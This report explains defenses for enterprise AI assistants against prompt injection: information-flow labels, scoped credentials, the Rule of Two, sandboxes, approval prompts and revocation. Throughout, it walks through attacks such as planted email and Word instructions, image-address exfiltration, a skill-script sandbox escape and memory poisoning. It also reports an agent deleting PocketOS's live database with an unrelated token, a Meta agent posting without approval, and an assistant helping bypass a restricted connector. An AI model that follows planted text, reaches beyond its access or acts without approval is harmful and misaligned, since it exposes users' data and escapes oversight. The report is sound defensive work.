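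In AgentDojo's tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner sometimes opened hidden text. AgentDojo's attacks are old and fixed, so the absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence for FIDES than the fact that its rules do not depend on an attack's wording. Across the four test suites, the plain agent completed 70 to 99% of tasks, and FIDES with its rules on completed 41 to 59%.

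### Dana's price list, step by step

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to summarize the supplier's email and reply with the current price list, which the firm has shared with its staff and its trading partners, including the supplier. The email contains a planted request to attach the salary list. HR has misfiled that list in a folder open to all 1,000 staff, so Dana's permissions would let the assistant fetch it.

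With FIDES, the request runs as follows:

| Step | Integrity | Who may read the result | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana makes her request | Trusted | Anyone | Full text |
| A tool fetches the supplier's email | Untrusted | Dana, supplier | A name |
| The quarantined model summarizes it | Untrusted | Dana, supplier | A name |
| A tool fetches the price list | Trusted | Staff, trading partners | A name |
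| The planner asks to send the list to the supplier | Trusted | – | Confirmation |
| The platform shows Dana the summary | Untrusted | Dana, supplier | – |

The fifth step satisfies both rules because the planner has read only Dana's request and the supplier is among the list's readers. The supplier's address must also come from a trusted source, such as the firm's contact records. A sender field may be acceptable if the mail server has authenticated it, but an address in the email body is not.

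The planted request has reached only the quarantined model, which may obey it but has no tool for fetching the salary list. The worst result is therefore a strange summary.

Now suppose the planner opens the email, perhaps to see which price list the supplier means. The context becomes untrusted. The planner follows the planted request, fetches the salary list and tries to send it to the supplier. However convincing the email was, the platform refuses the call, because trusted action fails when untrusted text is in the context and permitted flow fails when the recipient is not one of the staff.

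Dana's assistant can still send the price list, because Kolluri and colleagues let a tool that sends data proceed if either rule holds, and permitted flow holds for the list. A planted email could therefore make the assistant send the list without Dana asking, but only to someone who is allowed to have it. A stricter firm could require both rules, but would then have to ask Dana to approve this reply.

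The rules protect only the routes they cover. FIDES checks labels before tool calls but normally treats an answer to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, the answer contained the image address that carried the data out. If the quarantined model summarized mail from ten senders together, one sender could try to extract the other nine messages this way. The platform therefore has to treat loading an image as sending data and apply the permitted-flow rule to the address.

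### Enforcing the rules with types

Zhou and colleagues get similar protection from the programming language Haskell. As in other typed languages, every value and function has a type, and a checker rejects a program before it runs if the types do not fit together. Haskell's types also show which outside effects a program can have, so a program whose type is "integer" can calculate a number but cannot delete a file.

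In the ELBA system, the agent acts by writing small Haskell programs. The developer specifies the type that each program must have, and the checker sends any program that does not match that type back to the model for another try. For the Slack tests, ELBA also used LIO, an existing Haskell library that tracks integrity and confidentiality while the program runs. Each computation has a current label that becomes stricter as the computation reads data. If a program reads an outside web page and then tries to write somewhere that accepts only trusted data, LIO stops it.

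The agent can also have a sub-agent read the supplier's email in a closed-off computation. The sub-agent returns a sealed result, much like a named variable in FIDES. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the sub-agent can still use tools, as long as its current label permits each call.

ELBA's guarantees depend on the language, the checker, the libraries and the developer's definitions being correct. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all correctly typed programs also holds for programs written by an agent, provided each one goes through the checker first. The proof also covers the ordinary application code around the agent. With policies on, the four models completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as with CaMeL, and with policies off they completed 14 to 18. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the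 model again as new data comes in.

### What the checks cost

| Design | Test | Tasks completed without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, four suites, GPT-4o | 70–99% | 41–59% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo Slack suite, four models | 13–17 of 21 | 4–6 of 21 |
| ELBA | AgentDojo Slack suite, four models | 14–18 of 21 | 8–10 of 21 |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, three models | 63–76% | 35–60% |
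| PACE | AgentDojo, three models | 63–76% | 60–75% |

"Without checks" means a plain agent in the FIDES row and the last two rows. In the Slack rows, it means the same system with its policies turned off.

The last two rows come from *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports the most progress on cost. PACE makes two checks immediately before each tool call. It traces the recorded paths by which untrusted or protected data could have influenced the call, and it compares the call's concrete effects with an authorization that software has derived from the user's own request. The authorization limits the purpose, resources, budget and time. Dana's request would authorize sending the price list to the supplier, and nothing in the email could extend that authorization to the salary list.

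Across the full benchmarks, PACE lowered the task completion rate by at most three percentage points. In a smaller test with attacks that adapted to the defense, 21 of 30 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%.

However, Li and colleagues did not test the version of PACE that carries the full guarantee. In the version they tested, the authorization check can restore a call that the path check would have blocked. An experiment on a subset of AgentDojo shows why they allowed this. The agent completed 13.6% of tasks with the path check alone, down from 76.8%, and 64.6% with the authorization check alone. PACE thus keeps the drop in task completion small largely by relying on the authorization when the two checks disagree. But on a subset of another benchmark, AgentDyn,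 the full combination halved the completion rate from 66.7% to 33.3%.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to the stricter designs. A plain agent in a benchmark acts without asking anyone, whereas many real products require a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore measured the share of tasks that an agent could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, that share was 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action, 50.1% for FIDES, and 59.1% for their own system, Prudentia, which gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can plan around them.

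This comparison fits a company that would otherwise ask for approval every time, but not one that currently lets its assistant act freely. The second company would mainly notice that some requests had stopped working.

### When labels spread

A model mixes everything in its context, so it is safest to assume that every input has influenced every output, and labels accumulate as the model reads more. If Dana's planner opens both the supplier's email and the salary list, only Dana may read its later output, because {Dana, supplier} ∩ staff = {Dana}. The planner then cannot write anything to the supplier, even a note about the delivery date. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and counts it among the main unsolved problems.

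Hiding results behind names postpones the problem, which is enough for many tasks. In the FIDES experiments with the rules on, FIDES completed 47.6% of the Slack tasks, compared with 20% for a plain agent that had labels but hid nothing.

Researchers are also trying to measure which inputs actually influenced an output, so that the software can drop the other labels. *GIF* (2026) calculates how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of the input, and uses this to bound how much information could have passed. *Sightline* (2026) tested a method of this kind on AgentDojo. The method removed more of the unnecessary labels than any of seven rivals, the best of which removed 38.3%. It let no attack past an integrity rule, but it kept the labels of "almost all" the attacks, so it dropped a few it should have kept. A company that relies on such estimates gives up some of the certainty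 it wanted from labels, and an attacker could look for text whose influence the method underestimates.

### Documents that the assistant should obey

If Dana asks the assistant to carry out the supplier's to-do list, the assistant cannot plan the work without reading untrusted text. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent finds. They do in only 5% of tasks in the office suite, but in over 40% in the banking and Slack suites. Many of FIDES's failures in the banking suite came on tasks in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the rules blocked the payment, as the designers intended.

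Fixed-form answers handle some of these cases. The planner can query whether an email requests a meeting, receive only "yes", and have the quarantined model fill in the date and time. The email then affects the calendar entry but cannot make the assistant do anything except create it.

For longer instructions, Prudentia can prompt the user to endorse a document, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, Dana can read it and endorse it once instead of approving ten separate actions. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia required 19.2 human decisions over the whole AgentDojo test, against 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks. If Dana overlooks a planted line when she endorses the email, that line becomes trusted too.

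The firm's own written policies are easier to handle. If only a few people can edit the policy folder, an administrator can label its contents trusted. The rule about estimated delivery dates can then reach the planner while the supplier's email stays hidden. Digital signatures could extend this to outside documents, although a signature proves who wrote a document, not that its instructions are safe.

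### Who writes the rules

Somebody has to label the data and decide what each tool may do. Willison is uneasy about leaving this to users because he sometimes struggled to configure permissions for Amazon's cloud services himself, even after two decades of security work. A wrong rule can undo a good design. Anthropic's Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown sites, but let the network command "ping" run freely. Ping looks up site names, so data could leak through those lookups, as it could in Amazon's sandbox.

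A company's existing access-control lists supply confidentiality labels, though any oversharing in the lists carries over to the labels. An email's sender and recipients are a reasonable first guess at who may read it. Kolluri and colleagues maintain that trusted action and permitted flow are enough for most practical cases. If so, the administrator would mainly have to sort tools by whether they change something, send something or only read. For tools that nobody has labelled yet, *APPA* (2026) keeps a list of unresolved sources and allows a call only if it would also pass once someone had supplied the missing labels.

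Rules that depend on meaning are harder to enforce with code. A firm may want its assistant never to send "sensitive" information to suppliers, but code cannot apply that rule until someone defines "sensitive". A model could translate the rule into a formal one, but nobody would know for certain whether it matched what the firm meant. An attacker at least could not rewrite the rule, as long as the translation used only the firm's own text.

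### False information in a permitted answer

A labeled statement can still be false. If the supplier's email gives a false delivery date, the quarantined model will include it in the summary, and the platform is allowed to show it to Dana. An email can also cause the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. Neither outcome breaks a rule, because neither involves a forbidden action.

Code can still keep false data out of the important parts of an action. A firm could require that the bank account for every payment come from its accounting system, so that an account number from an email would be rejected. Zhou and colleagues tested a harmless version of this on 100 tasks in which an agent compiled academic references. The types in ELBA allowed only entries fetched from a bibliographic database. None of its 925 citations had false details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent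 with a search tool. This works when a trusted source exists for the fact. The supplier is the only source for the delivery date, so the best the platform can do is show Dana where the date came from.

### Leaks that the tracking misses

The guarantees also depend on the labels following the data everywhere. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps in CaMeL. In the first, a program sets a public flag to "rich" and changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never touches the flag, so CaMeL does not mark it as secret, and a later line can send an email that reveals the high balance. The second gap is in the ordinary code that reruns a program after a policy refusal. Whether the policy refuses can depend on a secret, so repeated runs can reveal that secret one bit at a time. Exploiting either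 leak is harder than planting an email, because an outsider cannot write CaMeL's programs directly.

Garby and colleagues address this with a small programming language for agents. A computer-checked proof shows that labels follow the data through every program written in the language, apart from exceptions the programmer explicitly declares. On AgentDojo's banking tests, an agent written in this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks turned off, and withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks.

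Memory is a more practical gap for an office assistant. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores a confidential forecast in one session and puts it in a report days later. If the platform saves the text without its labels, the second session treats it as ordinary data. The remedy is to store the labels too. The paper's tool does this, but it examines logs afterwards, so it can find such a leak but does not block it.

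The published test results also conflict. Zhou and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL, but Li and colleagues recorded success rates of 28% and 36% in the worst attack group with two of their three models. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Costa and colleagues checked AgentDojo's results by hand and found that it sometimes counts an action as a successful attack even though a policy had blocked it or properly allowed it. A buyer should therefore ask which actions got through, as well as how many.

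### Use in commercial products

Public evidence of commercial use of these designs is limited. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* is one vendor's account of a product built this way, with agents that approve and deny employees' requests for access to company systems. The company extended Willison's two-model design to several agents with different clearance levels, and put barriers between outside text and the controls that grant access. ConductorOne is much smaller than the companies that sell general office assistants, and its agents do a narrower job.

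Google limits which websites an AI agent in its Chrome browser may read from or change. Like the designs above, this measure relies on the source of the data, not its wording, but it tracks whole websites instead of individual pieces of text. Microsoft's researchers have published the code for FIDES. In February 2026, though, Kolluri and colleagues described GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's computer-use agent as relying on human confirmation before consequential actions.

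The ReLeak attacks suggest that in the summer of 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot either had no permitted-flow rule or did not apply one to images, generated files and programs. Applying such a rule there would have blocked all three attacks, because the attacker was not permitted to read the stolen data.

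## Limiting what one successful attack can reach

Dana's firm cannot assume that its vendor enforces such a rule on every route, so it has to plan for a planted email that works. The damage then depends on the blast radius, which is the data and actions an attacker can reach after one successful compromise. Four quantities describe it:

- how much data the attacker can read
- which actions the attacker can have the assistant take
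- how many people this affects
- how long it takes until someone cuts off the access

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, defines the "maximum completed effect" as the most serious outcome an agent can bring about before another independent decision. In its example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each message, the agent cannot send one by itself. But by then it has already read the sensitive records, and it may have another way to disclose them.

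The expected loss from an attack is roughly the chance that it succeeds multiplied by its blast radius, the damage it does if it succeeds. A better classifier lowers that chance, while narrower permissions reduce the blast radius without changing that chance. Halving either one halves the expected loss, but the firm can be more certain about the blast radius because it can count the documents and tools that an account can reach, whereas the success rate depends on attackers who adapt.

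### One attack under three sets of permissions

Suppose instructions in the supplier's email take control of the assistant once, while it is looking up the delivery date for Dana and passing it to the account manager. The damage depends on which credentials the assistant holds at that moment.

| | Service account | Dana's permissions | Credentials for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents within reach | Up to 2 million | 40,000 | 200 |
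| Actions | Anything the connectors can do | Anything Dana may do | Look up the order, message the account manager |
| People affected | All 1,000 staff and every customer | Dana, her colleagues and her customers | Dana, the account manager and one customer |
| Access ends | When someone revokes the account | When the firm ends Dana's session | When the task ends |

The figure of 2 million applies only if the platform's own permission filter fails, whereas the other two hold even then.

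All three counts are upper limits. The attacker needs time to read the documents and an exit channel to send them through. If N is the number of documents within reach, r the number the attacker can take per minute, and t the minutes until someone cuts off access, the attacker gets at most

min(N, r × t)

If an attacker copies 20 documents a minute and the firm stops them after an hour, they get at most 1,200 documents with either the service account or Dana's permissions, and 200 with the task credentials. Copying all 40,000 of Dana's documents would take 33 hours, and copying the service account's 2 million would take 69 days. Fast detection can therefore make up for some excess access, but not all of it, because an attacker who searches for "salary" or "password" takes the most damaging documents first, and the service account can reach more damaging ones than Dana can.

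A low count can also mislead. If the 200 documents include the customer's contract, the supplier can still get the price.

The service account is the most convenient of the three. Task credentials reduce usefulness the most, because something has to choose the 200 documents before the assistant has read any of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts this with a phone app, whose developer knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. A general agent gets a new task with every request, so the platform has to predict the permissions from a request written in ordinary language. If a customs notice outside the 200 explains the late delivery, the assistant will miss it or have to request more access.

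That prediction should use only Dana's request. If the platform added documents because the supplier's email mentioned them, the supplier would be helping to set the limits.

### Separate assistants for sensitive departments

The firm could give HR its own assistant, with its own index, credentials and chat logs, and leave the sales staff's assistant unconnected to the HR system. An attacker who took over Dana's assistant with an email, or broke into the sales assistant's database as CodeWall's agent broke into Lilli's, would then have no connection to HR records.

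A cheaper option is to use one product with different settings for each department. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for AI products, describes this approach for Microsoft's Cowork in *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026). The paper's middle settings profile offers Cowork only to chosen groups and blocks plugins that write to outside services, and its strictest turns Cowork off. Different settings limit what a planted instruction can do, but an intruder still has only one platform to break into.

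Separation prevents assistants from answering some ordinary questions. If Dana wants to know who is covering for an account manager on leave, the answer may be in a system that her assistant cannot search. The firm also has to maintain more sets of permissions.

Documents still pass between departments and can carry planted text. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes how Håkon Måløy demonstrated this in Word. Måløy put hidden instructions in a market analysis and had Copilot draft a quarterly report. Copilot searched his OneDrive storage for sources, found the analysis outside the folder that held the other sources, and used it. Copilot then halved every financial figure in the report and copied the instructions into it in small white letters. Word removes colour and font size before it passes text to the model, so the model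 can read white text as easily as black.

Måløy then had Copilot draft the next quarter's report from the first report alone, without the market analysis. Copilot halved those figures too and copied the instructions again. He did not test separate assistants, but if Dana sent such a report to HR, the HR assistant would receive the instructions in a file that a colleague had produced. The instructions do not spread by themselves, since someone has to start another draft or edit with the infected file each time.

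Microsoft first blocked the wording Måløy had used and later moved Word to a newer model. Måløy changed the instructions, and The Hacker News reports that the attack still worked when he published it on July 28, 144 days after he told Microsoft about it.

### Credentials that last for one task

Platforms can issue narrow credentials through OAuth token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another with less authority. In the sequence OpenAI describes, Dana's request creates a task, which the platform represents with a token identifying her, the running agent and the permitted purpose. When the agent needs the customer database, the platform exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that works only for that system and that kind of action. The database then runs its own authorization check on the request. A trusted service can hold the credentials outside the model's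 context, so planted text cannot make the model repeat them.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), the open standard for connecting assistants to other systems, has rules of this kind. Under its July 2026 revision, a program that requests a token must name the server it wants to use, and each server must check that the token was issued for it. Servers also must not accept a token meant for another service and pass it along. Without these rules, someone who controlled a calendar server could take the token Dana's assistant presented there and try it on the customer database.

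These rules leave gaps. WorkOS (2026) notes in a developer guide that authorization is still optional in the protocol. The permissions in OAuth tokens are also coarse. AuthZed, which sells permission software, notes that they describe what an agent may do in general but do not determine access to individual resources. A token might allow the assistant to read customer records, but the database would have to restrict it to the records of one customer. Reducing access from 40,000 documents to 200 therefore takes work in every connected system.

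The third gap is that a short token lifetime, though good protection against theft, does less against prompt injection. A stolen ten-minute token soon stops working, whereas the tokens stolen from Drift worked for days. But an attacker who controls the assistant through a planted email doesn't need to steal anything, because the platform will keep issuing fresh tokens for as long as the task runs. Against that attacker, a credential's narrow purpose protects more than its short lifetime.

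Many companies still use keys that work for months. According to Okta's *Threat Research*, three in four plugins for Microsoft's Security Copilot can use long-lived keys. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 24,008 secrets in public configuration files related to the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 still worked.

An exposed access token can undo careful limits elsewhere. In April 2026, a programming agent working for the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials in a test system and tried to fix the problem. According to GitGuardian, it found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Nobody had attacked the agent. It was able to read a token that gave far more access than the task needed.

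#### A new token that bypassed a connector

In November 2026 the security company NordLayer described an employee who wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, a system for company documentation. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the company's official connector appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether a newly created access token would give the assistant another way to reach them, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

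The company had restricted the connector but left another route into Confluence open. The employee may have just wanted to finish a task, and the token probably opened only pages that the employee could already read in a browser. But a successful attack could now reach more, because an injected instruction could access those pages through the assistant. Any log the connector kept would also have missed the new traffic.

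Confluence itself would have to enforce the limit, for example by refusing tokens that the company has not approved. Companies should also provide an approved route, as TechRadar recommends, because staff who cannot do their work through the official connector have a reason to look for another. NordLayer sells the monitoring product that found this case and has not named the company, so the case shows how this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

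### Separating reading from acting

A firm can also prevent the part of the system that reads outside text from taking important actions. Willison's two-model pattern does this within one request. A simpler option is to run two separate assistants, one that answers questions but has no tools for sending or changing anything, and one that can act but never opens outside mail.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a test for developers. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

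- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision from a person or another reliable check. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context.

The rule leaves Dana several choices. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders and keep its access to private data and its ability to act (BC). It could read any mail and act, but have no access to private data (AC). Or it could read her mail and the customer database, and send messages only if the recipient is trusted or she has checked the draft (AB). Meta also allows an agent to change configuration once during a session. For example, the agent could start by searching the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it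 opens internal systems.

The rule is wider than Willison's three conditions because C includes changes as well as communication. It would cover an email that tells the assistant to delete complaints from the customer database, if the firm counts the database as sensitive. Otherwise, the assistant would have only A and C, which the rule allows.

The rule does not deal well with Måløy's attack on Word. Copilot read an untrusted market analysis and private financial figures, then wrote a draft for the person who had asked for it. On the natural reading, Copilot had only properties A and B and so satisfied the rule, yet its draft halved the figures. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover false information in an agent's answer, and classes such errors among the less serious results of injection. For a firm that sets its budget from the report, halved figures could cost more than a leaked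 price.

If saving a document counts as a change, Copilot had all three properties and the rule required supervision. But the user would be approving a document in which the false numbers look plausible and the planted text is invisible. The second draft is an even harder case because it used only an internal report. A firm applying the rule would probably decide that the session contained no untrusted input and let the assistant send messages freely. Counting properties separately for each session misses text that moves from one session to the next. Information-flow labels could catch that text if the platform saved them with the report.

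### Restricted networks and sandboxes

A firm can restrict an assistant's network access to a list of approved destinations. This leaves fewer routes for data to get out, but Copilot's lists failed in EchoLeak and SearchLeak because an approved Microsoft service forwarded the request.

Approving a destination can also allow too much when outsiders have accounts there. In early 2026, PromptArmor attacked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that runs on the user's own computer and is separate from Microsoft's similarly named product. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows planted instructions making the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The agent has to contact Anthropic to use its models, so blocking the company's address would have stopped it from working. The software would instead have to check whose account receives the files.

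Sandboxes are most useful for assistants that write code, because nobody can predict everything such code will do. Microsoft's Cowork runs in one, which the company's *Copilot Cowork common questions* describes as "a secure, isolated environment".

PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a way out of the sandbox. A user has downloaded a "skill" (a file of instructions that can come with scripts) for comparing documents. When the user asks Cowork to check a contract against a proposal, one of the scripts produces a real report but also contacts the attacker's server. The script then runs any commands the attacker sends and returns the results. PromptArmor used this to list the victim's Outlook messages and read an email thread about a deal.

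Pressing the stop button ended Cowork's turn but not the programs already running in the background. A user who noticed something odd and pressed it would have had no reason to suspect the theft was continuing. PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, 2026, and says it was fixed by August 19.

Cowork's sandbox had also never limited access to the mail and files that the user could open, since the agent needs those for its work. While the network block held, the script could read them but had no direct way to send them out. Once the block failed, the attack could expose everything the agent could reach with the user's permissions. A firm that relies on a sandbox still needs narrow permissions in case the sandbox fails.

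Such failures are not rare. ReLeak's code flaw and Rubrik's ChatMate attack both got past the restrictions on Copilot's code. Rubrik Zero Labs reports that Copilot normally refused to run suspicious-looking code, but that the lab's researchers found a reliable way to make it run anything. According to HeadTopics, Rubrik's Ori Lahav considers AI sandboxes the same in principle as older kinds of containment, and blames the escape on a sandbox that exposed more to attack than necessary.

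### Human approval

Microsoft says Cowork's "primary safety mechanism" is asking the user for approval before it sends or posts anything. These requests can reduce the most an attack can do to almost nothing, as long as the agent always asks and the user understands the request.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) reports that Cowork sent emails and Teams messages to the user's own account without asking for approval, and that users had no setting to change this. Opening such a message loads any external image it contains, so data can leak by the same route as in EchoLeak. Microsoft presumably exempted these messages from approval because sending a message to oneself seems harmless.

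PromptArmor's planted instructions took up five lines of an 81-line skill file. When the user asked for a summary of the week's work, the instructions made Cowork collect links that let anyone download recent files without signing in. Cowork put the links into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, the links reached the attacker. The attack worked in all five trials. Cowork took more files with Claude Opus 4.7 selected than on the automatic setting, because that model searched more thoroughly for recent documents.

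An approval prompt might not have helped even if Cowork had shown one. PromptArmor found that the harmful part of the message stayed hidden even when the user expanded the record of Cowork's actions. A preview that displayed the message as Teams would have shown a tidy summary and no visible address, so it would have looked harmless.

PromptArmor presented the self-addressed messages as a risk in the product's design and has reported a fix only for the sandbox flaw. Microsoft has since made Cowork generally available to commercial customers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Brings Copilot Cowork to General Availability with New Compliance Controls*. Microsoft promises in its current instructions that Cowork will ask for permission before "certain actions", and it tells users that they are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf.

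In the meantime, administrators can stop Cowork from obtaining download links for chosen SharePoint sites or for files with a given label, though Cowork can still use the text of those files. PromptArmor warns that this severely restricts staff, who can then open the files only in a browser and cannot download, print or edit them in Word or Excel. The setting may suit a folder of salary records, but probably not all of a firm's files.

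Cowork's approval options can weaken the check further. Microsoft lets users choose "Don't ask again" for similar actions, or approve several waiting actions at once. "Don't ask again" lasts only for the current conversation, which Microsoft says limits the potential damage. Within that conversation, though, an instruction in a later email could make Cowork send a message without asking again. PromptArmor advises companies to forbid "Don't ask again" for any action that sends or changes data. Scheduled tasks are harder to fix because they may run when nobody is watching, and a poisoned skill can take effect again every week.

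#### A human step at Meta

An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows that a person who acts on an AI agent's advice does not necessarily check it first. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyze it. Futurism reports that the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong, and this let engineers see large amounts of company and user data without authorization. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to Futurism, and over two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that no user data had been mishandled.

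Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew it was a bot, and that other checks would have prevented the exposure. That may all be true, but it also shows the problem with relying on a human step. The agent didn't need permission to make changes because the employee already had it. The damage an assistant can cause just by giving answers therefore includes anything its readers are able to do.

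A planted email could cause the same kind of harm as the Meta incident, which involved no attacker, by making the assistant recommend a change to a folder's sharing settings. To catch this, a person needs information that did not come from the assistant. Dana, for example, can check a new bank account number by calling the supplier on a number from an old contract. Rereading the assistant's summary would not help, because the summary is based on the attacker's text. An approval request for a risky change should therefore show the original source and the exact effect, and preferably go to someone who knows what the setting should be.

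### Logs and fast revocation

Logs help shorten the last of the four quantities, the time until someone cuts off access. A log entry that records only "Dana opened the file" is of little use, because it doesn't show whether she or the assistant opened it. OpenAI recommends records that connect the person who started the work to the agent, the task, each action and its effect. With such records, the firm could find every task in which the supplier's email was in the context and see what the assistant did next.

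Revocation then requires the firm to stop issuing new credentials, end running tasks, and make the connected systems reject credentials issued earlier. Disabling a sign-in may do only the first. Cowork has a similar gap. When an administrator withdraws a plugin, Cowork removes it only from new conversations, and Microsoft says that conversations already in progress are not interrupted. If the plugin is malicious, the administrator would want those conversations interrupted.

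Even good alarms are too slow to prevent some damage. Nobody could have reacted in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database. Safeguards that work without an alarm can help, such as a cap on how many documents one task may open per minute, or backups that the agent's credentials cannot delete. If a cap reduced the attacker's rate from 20 documents a minute to two, an hour of undetected access would yield at most 120 documents instead of 1,200. The cap would also slow down an employee with a good reason to search a large archive.

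Revoking credentials does not remove instructions an attacker has stored in an assistant's memory. Varonis showed this with CoSnitch, another attack on Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. When Copilot summarized a malicious web page, the page's instructions could enter Copilot's permanent memory. According to Varonis, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the instructions survived password changes, ended sessions and re-enrollment of the user's device. The web address in the attack belongs to the consumer version of Copilot, but company assistants have memory too.

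Custom skills create a similar problem. Cowork loads them from a folder in the user's OneDrive at the start of each conversation, and PromptArmor notes that anyone who can write to that folder can plant one. If the firm locked Dana's account, changed her password and let her back in, a planted skill would be active again in her next conversation. So after an attack, the firm has to search her assistant's memory, skills, scheduled tasks and recently generated documents for planted text before it restores the assistant's access.
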